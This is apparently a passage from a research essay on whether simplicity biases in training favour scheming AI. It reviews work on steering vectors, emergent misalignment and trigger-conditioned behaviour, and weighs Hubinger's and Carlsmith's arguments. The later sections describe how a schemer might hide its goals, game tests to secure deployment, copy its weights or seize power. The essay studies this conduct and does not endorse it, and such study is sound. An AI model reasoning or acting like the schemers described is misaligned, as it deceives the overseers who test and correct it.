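The training method mattered even more. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the model reached only 83% with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the performance of training with a right-or-wrong reward. They attribute the difference to the information in the training signal. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant to the task. A worked solution also contains many incidental choices of wording, and supervised training penalises the model for failing to predict them.

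Ease of learning is not a reliable measure of description length. The effective 208-bit change exists whichever training method developers use, but supervised training does not find it. If one goal takes a larger update than another, the form of the training data could be the reason.

### Steering with a single vector

Researchers can also add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a network's activations without changing its weights. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's activations on malicious answers and subtracted the average on harmless ones. Adding this vector made the model give malicious answers to ordinary questions. The vector has 5,120 numbers, compared with the model's 14 billion parameters.

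Training can find such vectors too. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer of a network. The vectors raised one Llama model's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as training all its weights. With three other models, the vectors fell five to seven points short of full training. Ordinary adapters closed most of that gap, so some of the improvement seems to require changes that depend on the input.

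Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adapters may work much like steering vectors. They trained a language model to choose risky options without telling it which options were risky, and the model could then identify itself as a risk-taker. The adapter shifted the activations along almost the same line whatever the model was reading, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When they instead trained a model to choose safe options, the words closest to the resulting vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as adapters on this task. The researchers propose that the network already represents the general concept and other parts of the network already use it, so training only has to push the activations towards it.

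Writing out 5,120 numbers of 16 bits each takes 81,920 bits, but specifying a vector that works may take far fewer. On one of their tasks, Wang and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points and got vectors that pointed in quite different directions, so many vectors can do the same job. If one random vector in a billion worked, and a sender and a receiver had the same long list of random vectors, the sender could identify a working one by its position in the list, which would take about 30 bits. Soligo and colleagues' vector might also have a short description, because a program could recompute it from the network and a sample of good and bad answers. Nobody has found out how short these descriptions can be, so 81,920 bits is only a loose upper limit, and we can't use it to check Carlsmith's estimate of 50 bits for pointing at a concept.

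Another result from Wang and colleagues is relevant to schemers, which must behave well until they see an opportunity. They trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A single vector, added whether or not the trigger was present, produced this conditional behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector makes the network check its activations for information left by the trigger. Conditional behaviour may therefore require little change to a network that already represents the condition. But this model was trained on examples that showed it what to do when the trigger appeared, whereas a schemer would have to recognise a chance to take power without having trained on one.

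### A concept the network had but did not use

A reasoning model sometimes stops, writes "Wait", and tries another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this behaviour, called backtracking, in an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's text, recorded the base model's activations shortly before each point where the reasoning model had backtracked, and used them to compute a steering vector.

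Adding the vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more often, but adding it to the base model did not. A vector from the reasoning model's own activations did not make the base model backtrack either. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The base model therefore already had the representation but did not use it to backtrack. Fine-tuning seems to have added a link from the representation to the behaviour.

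This is unusually direct evidence that representing something and acting on it are separate. It also shows that amplifying a representation is not always enough, because the network may lack a mechanism that responds to it. Ward and colleagues did not measure how small the missing connection could be, and they studied only one pair of models. The vector also explains only part of the behaviour, since the model sometimes backtracked when the representation was absent and sometimes did not when it was present.

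*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) compares base and reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters and concludes that fine-tuning reorganises how activations develop over a whole chain of reasoning. Such a broad change is compatible with a small repurposing cost, because changing a few numbers in an early layer can alter everything that later layers compute, and full fine-tuning may change much more than the behaviour requires. The experiments with 13 numbers and with steering vectors are more informative about the minimum change needed, because they restrict the change and test whether it still produces the behaviour.

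### Bad medical advice and general malice

Small changes are enough to produce many behaviours, but the simplicity argument also requires that some targets need smaller changes than others. The most detailed evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and others discovered when they trained language models to write insecure code. The models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 adapter can produce the effect, and that it also occurs in models with only half a billion parameters.

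Soligo and colleagues asked why a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour would learn to behave badly in general. In an earlier research post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they describe training a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions, such as ones about its wishes or opinions.

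Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad behaviour to medicine. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned. When it made up a twelfth, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model rarely gave bad medical advice either (less than 5% of the time).

The researchers finally got a narrow solution by adding a penalty to the training loss for changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The penalty was the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the original model's on questions from other fields. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A network can therefore represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

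To find out why, Soligo and colleagues compared general and narrow solutions in three forms: a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. All acted on layer 24 of the model's 48.

They measured efficiency by how low the training loss got for a change of a given size. The size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They scaled each finished solution up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at every size. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their best loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solutions' best.

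Stability is how well a solution withstands noise. They replaced each solution x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y has the same norm as x, the total size stays the same. With ε = 0.1, for example, the mixture contains 99.5% of the original and noise a tenth as large. At every level of noise, the narrow solutions' loss rose more than the general ones'.

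| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Bad medical advice | Bad medical advice, with a penalty on changes elsewhere |
| Bad advice on medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Best loss on the medical data | Lower | Higher |
| Norm at the best loss | Usually smaller | Usually larger |
| Rise in loss under noise | Slower | Faster |
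| Continued training without the penalty | Stays general | Becomes general |

The last row describes a separate test, in which Soligo and colleagues started from the narrow solutions, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vectors and the adapters returned to general misalignment. When they started from a general solution and trained with the penalty, it eventually became narrow.

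In the fine-tuning experiments, a general solution also changed the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than a narrow one with the same norm did. This suggests that the network uses the general concept in many places, so a small change to it has large effects. The result fits the idea that a network can more easily access concepts it uses often, whether or not they are simple in themselves.

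These measures are related to simplicity but are not in bits. A small norm makes a solution easy to reach from the pretrained weights. Stability resembles a low local learning coefficient, since in both cases the weights can vary without much harm. In principle, even a slight difference in stability could correspond to many bits. If a general vector tolerated 10% more noise than a narrow one in each of 5,120 directions, the region of equally good vectors around it would be 1.1⁵¹²⁰ times as large, a difference of about 700 bits. Soligo and colleagues did not calculate this, and adding random noise measures average stability across directions, not the volume of the region. They say their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalise.

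*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* notes that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. "Give bad medical advice" and "be evil" are both short phrases, and neither their length nor expert intuition showed which was easier for the network to learn. This is a reason to distrust similar guesses about paperclips and honesty.

### Why the narrow rule loses

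One explanation is that the narrow rule has an extra condition. The general rule is to behave badly, while the narrow rule is to behave badly only when the question is about medicine. That would make the general rule simpler, as the simplicity argument predicts.

But the general solution also fits the training data better, and the simplicity argument concerns models that fit it equally well. A commenter on the research post suggested how the narrow model's condition, that a question be medical, could raise its loss. A question about jaw pain, for example, could be medical or dental. If the narrow model assigns only a 95% probability to a question being medical, it must leave some probability for good advice. In an idealised case, the general model gives the bad answer a probability of 1 and the narrow model gives it 0.95. The narrow model's loss is then 0.074 bits higher per example, or about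 440 bits over 6,000 examples. On this account, SGD finds the general rule because its loss is lower, and would do so even without a bias towards simplicity.

Another commenter attributed the narrow model's higher loss to the penalty, since training a model to meet a second requirement usually makes it worse at the first. The return to general misalignment partly answers this objection, because it shows that ordinary training does not stay at the narrow solution once the penalty is removed. It doesn't show that every narrow solution must have a higher loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes a search over 29 learning schedules for one model and one kind of data. None of them combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour on general questions.

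The training data may also have made the general rule easier to learn. Soligo and colleagues generated the bad advice by giving another language model a two-sentence instruction to be subtly misaligned. A third commenter pointed out that learning the effect of that instruction could well be easier than learning a rule with an added condition. In this commenter's experience, changing a model's personality generally takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password.

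This may count against schemers, whose behaviour depends on whether they see an opportunity, if the network represents scheming as an added condition rather than a general disposition. The same commenter noted that some personalities produce conditional behaviour. A model generally disposed to do whatever training rewards may cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones, without a separate rule for each.

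Ordinary training sometimes finds a narrow solution. Soligo and colleagues got one by training a rank-1 adapter repeatedly on about four examples, though it gave bad medical advice much less often. Memorising four answers is presumably simpler than changing how the model behaves everywhere. Which rule is simplest overall depends on how much data it has to fit, as in Marty and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits.

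How readily fine-tuning repurposes a concept also depends on how much of the network can change. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code. After they trained a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after they trained all the weights on the same data. They explain that general malice is a shortcut that helps a limited-capacity adapter predict the insecure code, but is unnecessary when the whole network can learn the code's flaws directly.

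If they are right, the preference for the general rule partly reflects a shortage of trainable parameters. This resembles Carlsmith's suggestion that simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses. But the adapter and the full network also had different learning rates, and the result did not hold for all the training data. After training on bad medical advice, the fully trained 32-billion-parameter model still gave misaligned answers about 19% of the time.

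### How far the misalignment spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training made a model more malicious on some prompts than on others. If training simply switched on a single concept of evil, the model should become malicious to a similar degree on all of them. They collected 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully and recorded the model's activations on each before any harmful training. They used these activations to measure how far each prompt lay from the average of the training prompts. After training, they had another language model score the answers for malice from 0 to 100.

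The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more malicious the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the training. These figures make malice look somewhat easier to predict for a single prompt than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation.

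The form of the data mattered as much as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Such changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. The rate fell in both directions, so neither form is simply more harmful. How well the data convey a harmful idea to the network apparently depends on details a person would consider irrelevant.

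These results also challenge the claim that different harmful datasets all activate one shared direction. Soligo and colleagues had found cosine similarities above 0.8 between the misalignment vectors from several datasets. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* likewise reports that training on different harmful tasks changes the weights in similar directions. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets with similar formats but not for others.

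| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music, as code | −0.12 |

The next experiment tested whether removing a misalignment direction would remove the behaviour. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code increased it to 15.3%. There may be no single representation of "evil" inside the model, and so no single length for the description needed to locate it.

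Soligo and colleagues showed that, for the same medical data, a solution that spreads beyond medicine fits better and withstands more noise than one that doesn't. Li and colleagues showed that the spread is uneven and depends on the data. So a broad change can be easier to learn than a narrow one without necessarily repurposing a single well-defined concept. Whether something is a small extension of the training data depends on distance in the network's activations, which may not match the way people divide up subjects.

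Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give another reason to be careful about measuring the cost of repurposing by how fast a network learns. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed the misalignment, and further risky examples did not bring it back, so at first it seemed far easier to make the model safe than to make it misaligned.

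The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could make the model misaligned again. The difference in the first result came largely from the length of the answers, so it doesn't show that safety is a much easier goal to train. They also found no reliable connection between the model's behaviour and a sudden change in the adapter's weights that earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment.

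### From a manner of answering to a goal

Most of these experiments changed how a model answers, which is different from giving it a goal. A model that recommends unnecessary surgery in one reply and praises tyrants in the next may not be pursuing any goal. Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive, whereas a schemer would make plans and hide them.

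Fine-tuning may not amount to adopting a character. Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. The instructed models also gave malicious answers, but closeness to the training data did not consistently predict how malicious those answers were. The label "evil" therefore covers internal changes that generalise differently, and knowing how much it takes to produce one is little help in estimating how much it takes to produce the other.

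Experiments on systems that act are somewhat more relevant to goals. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot-control networks that improved after reinforcement learning. Adding the average shift in activations to the original networks recovered between 50% and 89.5% of the improvement, depending on the set of tasks. In one set, the success rate rose from 95.4% to 98.8%, compared with 99.2% after full training. But the robots were already attempting the right tasks, so adding the shift improved their skill without changing what they were trying to achieve. The same is true of image generators in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), where training only steering vectors improved the results more than ordinary reinforcement learning had. An older experiment did change where a maze-solving agent went, by editing activations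 that tracked its target's location, but the agent was small and had only one kind of task.

A more direct test would train one capable network separately towards several goals, such as honesty, reward and a long-term aim unrelated to its task. Researchers would use the same method and equally long answers for each goal, and find the smallest adapter that could instil it. They would also need to check that the network pursued the goal by unfamiliar means and in unfamiliar situations, because a network can learn to talk about a goal without acquiring it.

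Even that test would compare only upper limits on the number of bits each goal needs. Suppose the smallest successful change found took 300 bits for honesty and 200 bits for paperclips. The true minimums could still be 40 bits for honesty and 60 for paperclips, if the search came less close to the minimum for honesty. Showing that honesty needs more bits would require a lower limit for honesty, which fine-tuning can't supply.

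## From a difference in bits to a prediction about goals

Suppose someone showed that honesty takes 50 more bits to turn into a goal than paperclips do. By Carlsmith's reckoning this difference is negligible, because 50 bits, counted as 50 parameters, are one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. But if each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a model, the odds against the honest model are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) to 1, and training would practically never produce it.

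### Selection strength

Both conclusions rest on an assumption about how strongly training penalises each bit. Call this the selection strength, β. Suppose that, among models that do equally well in training, the probability of getting one with complexity K is proportional to 2^(−βK). The odds of one model against another are then

2^(−βΔK)

where ΔK is the first model's complexity minus the second's. If β is 0, simplicity makes no difference. If β is 1, every extra bit halves a model's chances. The table gives the odds in favour of the simpler model.

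| β | Gap of 10 bits | Gap of 50 bits | Gap of 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 10¹⁵ to 1 | 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 10³⁰¹ to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.07 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 10³⁰ to 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.007 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

Hubinger's figures of 10 and 10,000 bits fit the top row. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he says that developers are "some number of bits underwater", meaning that they must apply that much pressure towards the good model to offset training's bias against it. He thought they might manage 10 bits with something like ensembling (combining several models), but that 10,000 might require reshaping how training works. These are bits of *odds*, which equal the difference in description length only if β is 1. If β were 0.001, a schemer with a goal 10,000 bits shorter would leave developers only about 10 bits underwater. Carlsmith's impression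 is that Hubinger imagines SGD choosing models in proportion to their simplicity, but Carlsmith does not assume this himself.

Carlsmith's own comparison makes most sense if simplicity matters because it frees parameters that can be used to get more reward. Fifty spare parameters in a trillion can't add much reward, but a small share of capacity doesn't guarantee a small β. If 1% more parameters would lower a language model's loss by 0.001 bits per word, fifty more would lower it by 5 × 10⁻¹² bits per word. An ideal Bayesian learner adds up even differences this small, so after ten trillion words it would have 50 bits of evidence for the model with the spare parameters, which is 10¹⁵ to 1 again. After a million words it would have 0.000005 bits. SGD isn't an ideal Bayesian learner, and I would expect the noise between batches of data to drown out so small an effect, but the small share of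 capacity can't establish that without evidence about SGD.

### What evidence could fix β

β has no value apart from a way of measuring complexity. In a language where every description is twice as long, β is half as large. The measure must also be independent of how often training produces each model. Otherwise "simple" just means "probable", and β is 1 by definition.

With such a measure, researchers could estimate β directly by training many networks on a task where two goals earn the same reward but one takes, say, 20 bits more. If 900 of 1,000 runs ended with the simpler goal, the odds would be 9 to 1, or about 3.2 bits, and β would be about 3.2/20, or 0.16. Researchers would then repeat this with other gaps. If doubling the gap didn't roughly double the 3.2 bits, something other than simplicity would be affecting the result. A thousand runs can't measure odds much beyond 1,000 to 1,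 so if β is near 1, the gaps would have to be under about 10 bits, and nobody can measure a goal's complexity that finely.

There is already some evidence for whole functions. In the small networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, a function's probability under random weights fell roughly as 2^(−K) in the more ordered setting, so β was near 1. In the chaotic setting β was lower, and they could not raise it much above 1 in any setting. They also tested a learner that picked at random among the functions that fitted the data, excluding any above a chosen complexity. It made the fewest errors when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and errors grew steadily as they relaxed the limit. Relaxing the limit hardly mattered for the ordered network, because its bias toward simple functions already kept complex ones from dominating. Hubinger had predicted something similar, that if models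 became available in order of simplicity, the first to fit the data would generalise best.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, fitted a preference for simplicity to trained transformers. In one task, a network is given balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. It can memorise the urns used in training and identify which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the mixture from the balls so far, which also works for new urns. Memorising gives better predictions in training but takes a longer description when there are many urns. They gave each strategy a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^q), where K is the length of the strategy's description, estimated by compressing its code and data. They then updated these probabilities using the training data. With three fitted numbers, including q, the formula predicted the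 networks' outputs on this task with an average rank correlation of 0.97.

Because q is an exponent, the penalty for an extra bit depends on how complex the strategy already is. If q = 0.5, for example, going from 100 bits to 120 changes the odds by a factor of 1.9, while going from 1,000,000 to 1,000,020 changes them by less than 1%. If large networks follow a law like this, and K covers the whole network, then a goal that is 20 bits shorter has almost no advantage. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that q fell as they made part of the network wider, so the penalty for complexity may be weaker in larger models.

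In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, as in the free energy formula, further training never overturns the preference for the simpler of two strategies that predict equally well. But their odds describe a single network whose predictions are a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. It isn't obvious what the same odds would mean for goals, since one network that is 90% saint and 10% schemer is different from ten training runs that produce nine saints and one schemer.

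The choice of optimizer could also matter. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions because they move more evenly through the space of functions than through the space of weights. If so, β would be lower for these methods. Scherlis and Belrose also propose a measurement that could help settle the question. Researchers would estimate the fraction of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training, which is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces it, and compare that fraction with the volume of weights that show the behaviour. If the fraction fell in proportion to the volume across many networks, training would be passing on the architecture's preference at full strength.

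### The simplest goal and the whole class

Knowing β would still not be enough to compare schemers with saints, because each class can contain many goals. The probability of a class depends on the sum of 2^(−βK) over its goals. Suppose β is 1, one class has a single goal of 20 bits, and another has 1,000 goals of 30 bits each. The first class has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, and the second has almost the same weight, 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰.

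| β | More probable class | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The 1,000 longer goals | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | The 1,000 longer goals | 31 to 1 |
| 1 | Neither | About even |
| 2 | The single shorter goal | 1,000 to 1 |

When β is 0, only the number of goals in each class matters, as in a pure counting argument. As β rises, the simplest goal in each class matters more, until comparing only those goals gives the right answer.

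When β is 1, the counting argument and the simplicity argument can be the same. Suppose a network stores its goal in 30 bits, and every setting that begins with a certain 10 bits leads to scheming. There are 2²⁰ such settings out of 2³⁰, so the counting argument gives a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. The simplicity argument gives the same probability because it takes 10 bits to specify "some schemer". Anyone who offers the two results as separate reasons to expect scheming has counted one reason twice.

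Hubinger said that, under a simplicity prior, comparing the simplest members of each class approximates counting the members of each class. A theorem in Epstein and Levin's *Sets Have Simple Members* (2011) supports this. They showed that under the universal prior, which gives an object a probability of about 2^(−K), a set can't be probable only because it has a vast number of complex members. The exceptions are "exotic" sets, which carry a great deal of information about which programs eventually stop, and Epstein and Levin argue that no process could generate such a set. Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin (2012), in *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory*, later proved a version of the result by turning it into a game between two players.

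A randomly chosen set shows why large sets tend to have simple members. Suppose we pick 2¹⁰⁰ strings at random from all 1,000-bit strings. Most have a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so together they have a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. But roughly one string in 2¹⁰⁰ can be compressed by 100 bits, so the set probably contains one with a description of only about 900 bits. That string alone has a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰⁰.

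The approximation is loose for this debate, because the theorem leaves out terms that grow with the logarithm of the quantities involved, and a few bits can change the odds a great deal. Suppose there is one long-term goal of 10 bits, two of 11 bits, four of 12 bits and so on, up to 109 bits. If β is 1, each of these 100 lengths has the same total weight, so the simplest goal has only 1% of the weight of its class. Judging schemers by their simplest goal would then understate their chances by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. An error of that size matters if schemers are ahead by 10 bits but hardly matters if they are ahead by 10,000. If β is less than 1, the theorem doesn't apply and the error can be much larger, because the longest goals dominate the total weight.

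### A schemer that wants hydrogen

The choice between the simplest goal and the whole class also affects which goal we should expect a schemer to have. Carlsmith considers someone who believes that SGD selects very hard for simple goals, that this favors schemers because their goals can be simpler, and that the path training takes can be ignored. That person should expect a schemer to have the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever it was trained to do. On this view, if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest such goal, a model trained to collect gold coins would end up with it, even if hydrogen never came up in training.

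Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path training takes. People who describe schemers usually imagine goals that are somehow connected to the training, such as getting gold things for all time or following one's curiosity. He adds that human goals are related to reproductive fitness in ways that are very easy to understand, though evolution may have been strongly path-dependent.

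The prediction also needs a large β. In the example with 100 lengths, if hydrogen is the 10-bit goal, it gets 1% of the schemers' total when β is 1 and 50% when β is 2. Mingard and colleagues found values near 1 for functions and could not get much higher. Someone who accepts a β of 1 can therefore reject the hydrogen prediction and still think that schemers are likely as a class. But simplicity then no longer predicts which goal a schemer will have, and the argument rests mostly on the number of possible goals.

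The hydrogen example suggests a test. If selection for simplicity were strong enough to decide the goal, models of the same design should acquire the same long-term goal whether they were trained on coins, computer code or conversation. If their goals differed in ways that reflected their training, that would count against strong selection, or show that training changes which goals are simple.

### Making goals from training cheaper

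One way to avoid the hydrogen prediction is to assume that a network can more easily repurpose concepts that were salient in its training. A network trained on gold coins would then be more likely to want gold than hydrogen. But the specified goal and reward would also benefit, as they would from shorter addresses. The invented figures below subtract 20 bits from each concept that featured in training.

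| Goal | Class | Bits without discount | Bits with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, for all time | Schemer | 15 | 15 |
| Gold, for all time | Schemer | 30 | 10 |
| Gold coins on the episode | Saint | 32 | 12 |
| Reward on the episode | Reward-seeker | 35 | 15 |

Without the discount, the simplest schemer leads the saint by 17 bits, or about 130,000 to 1 if β is 1. With it, the simplest schemer has gold as its goal, which is more believable, but its lead falls to 2 bits, or 4 to 1. Carlsmith allows that a schemer's goal could still be the simplest if some suitable goal was itself salient. But the lead now depends on comparing goals that all came up in training, not on the extreme simplicity of something like hydrogen.

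### Can a schemer keep its goal?

Strong selection for simplicity also undermines the usual motive for scheming, which is to stop training from changing the model's goal. Hubinger expects a schemer's goal to crystallize, or stop changing, except through updates from regularization, meaning pressures other than performance, such as a penalty on large weights. If SGD selects strongly for simplicity, those updates become the main effect of training on the goal, and scheming doesn't prevent them.

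Suppose a model wants gold for all time and knows that SGD will keep simplifying its goal until it wants hydrogen. Playing along with training now will help a later model get hydrogen, which won't produce more gold. Carlsmith concludes that the model may have no incentive to start scheming, and that its goal won't survive whether or not it schemes.

Hubinger's reply, which Carlsmith quotes, is that the model would reason about logical rather than physical causes. It would ask what sort of model it should be, without assuming that its good behaviour causes its goal to survive. It has "some (logical) chance" of being the model that the inductive biases favour, in which case it should make sure that its loss is good too. The chance is logical because facts about the training already determine the answer and the model just hasn't worked it out, much as a distant digit of pi is fixed before anyone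 computes it. Carlsmith answers that he isn't sure why a model would think it had such a chance if it can tell that its goal isn't optimally simple.

Carlsmith's answer seems right for a model that wants gold objects in kitchens and can see that "gold objects" is simpler. It is weaker where the comparison is close, since a model might know no better than its developers whether paperclips or staples are simpler for its own network. A schemer could also reason that training will end, or that a chance to act will come, before its goal has changed much. This reasoning is more plausible when β is low, but a low β also weakens the simplicity argument for expecting schemers. Hubinger avoids this conflict by keeping crystallized goals and convergence on the simplest model in separate scenarios. Anyone who assumes both has to explain why selection for simplicity would be strong enough to produce a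 schemer but stop before simplifying its goal.

### Adding selection by reward

All these odds compare models that earn exactly the same reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) covers the more general case. It treats a motivation as something that gains influence over a network's behaviour when the actions it favours lead training to reinforce it. The result depends on this selection together with "implicit priors", a catch-all for everything else that makes some motivations likelier. The post compares this roughly to Bayesian updating. In the notation used here, one could write

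log₂(odds of A against B) = bits of evidence from reward − βΔK + other priors

Schemers and reward-seekers both do very well on the first term, as does a patchwork of narrower motivations that together earn full reward. The developers' intended motivation does less well if the reward is flawed, because disobeying them then sometimes earns more reward.

Differences in reward can easily outweigh tens of bits of simplicity. Suppose a schemer is 50 bits simpler than its rival and β is 1. If scheming lowers its reward by the equivalent of 0.00005 bits of evidence per episode, it loses the whole advantage in a million episodes. The post gives reasons to expect scheming to lower reward somewhat. A schemer may mistake a trap for a real chance to take power, or may give up some influence in deployment to copy its weights elsewhere or make a deal with developers.

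The post uses simplicity differently from Hubinger's argument. Like *Fitness-Seekers*, it treats both scheming and reward-seeking as simple, but it contrasts them with a patchwork, which needs many parts. It compares schemers with reward-seekers by counting, which favours schemers, and by speed, which favours reward-seekers. It also lists salience as a reason to expect the *intended* motivation, since developers may describe that motivation to the model at length. It doesn't put a number on any of these priors. Anyone who does could count the same consideration twice, because simplicity and counting may partly measure the same thing at a β of 1.

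The post also recommends making predictions like samples from the posterior distribution, so that a motivation with a 20% probability is predicted one time in five, rather than always predicting the most probable motivation. This is because developers don't optimise models' behaviour without limit. Many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Continued selection by reward weakens some priors, such as those from pretraining, but not others.

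Selection continues after training, because developers test models and retrain or discard those that behave badly. The post describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, while a schemer that wants deployment has a reason to refuse. If 1% of reward-seekers and 50% of schemers passed, testing alone would multiply the odds of a schemer relative to a reward-seeker by 50, a shift of 5.6 bits. If the two goals differ in simplicity by only a few bits, the choice of tests could matter more than that difference.

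A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes a larger omission from the model: the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation on its motivations, which might turn out to be their dominant cause. The post also predicts that motivations will keep changing in deployment, especially as AIs get better at remembering, communicating with one another and controlling their own learning. An AI might therefore later act on a different goal from the one that had the shortest description at the end of training.
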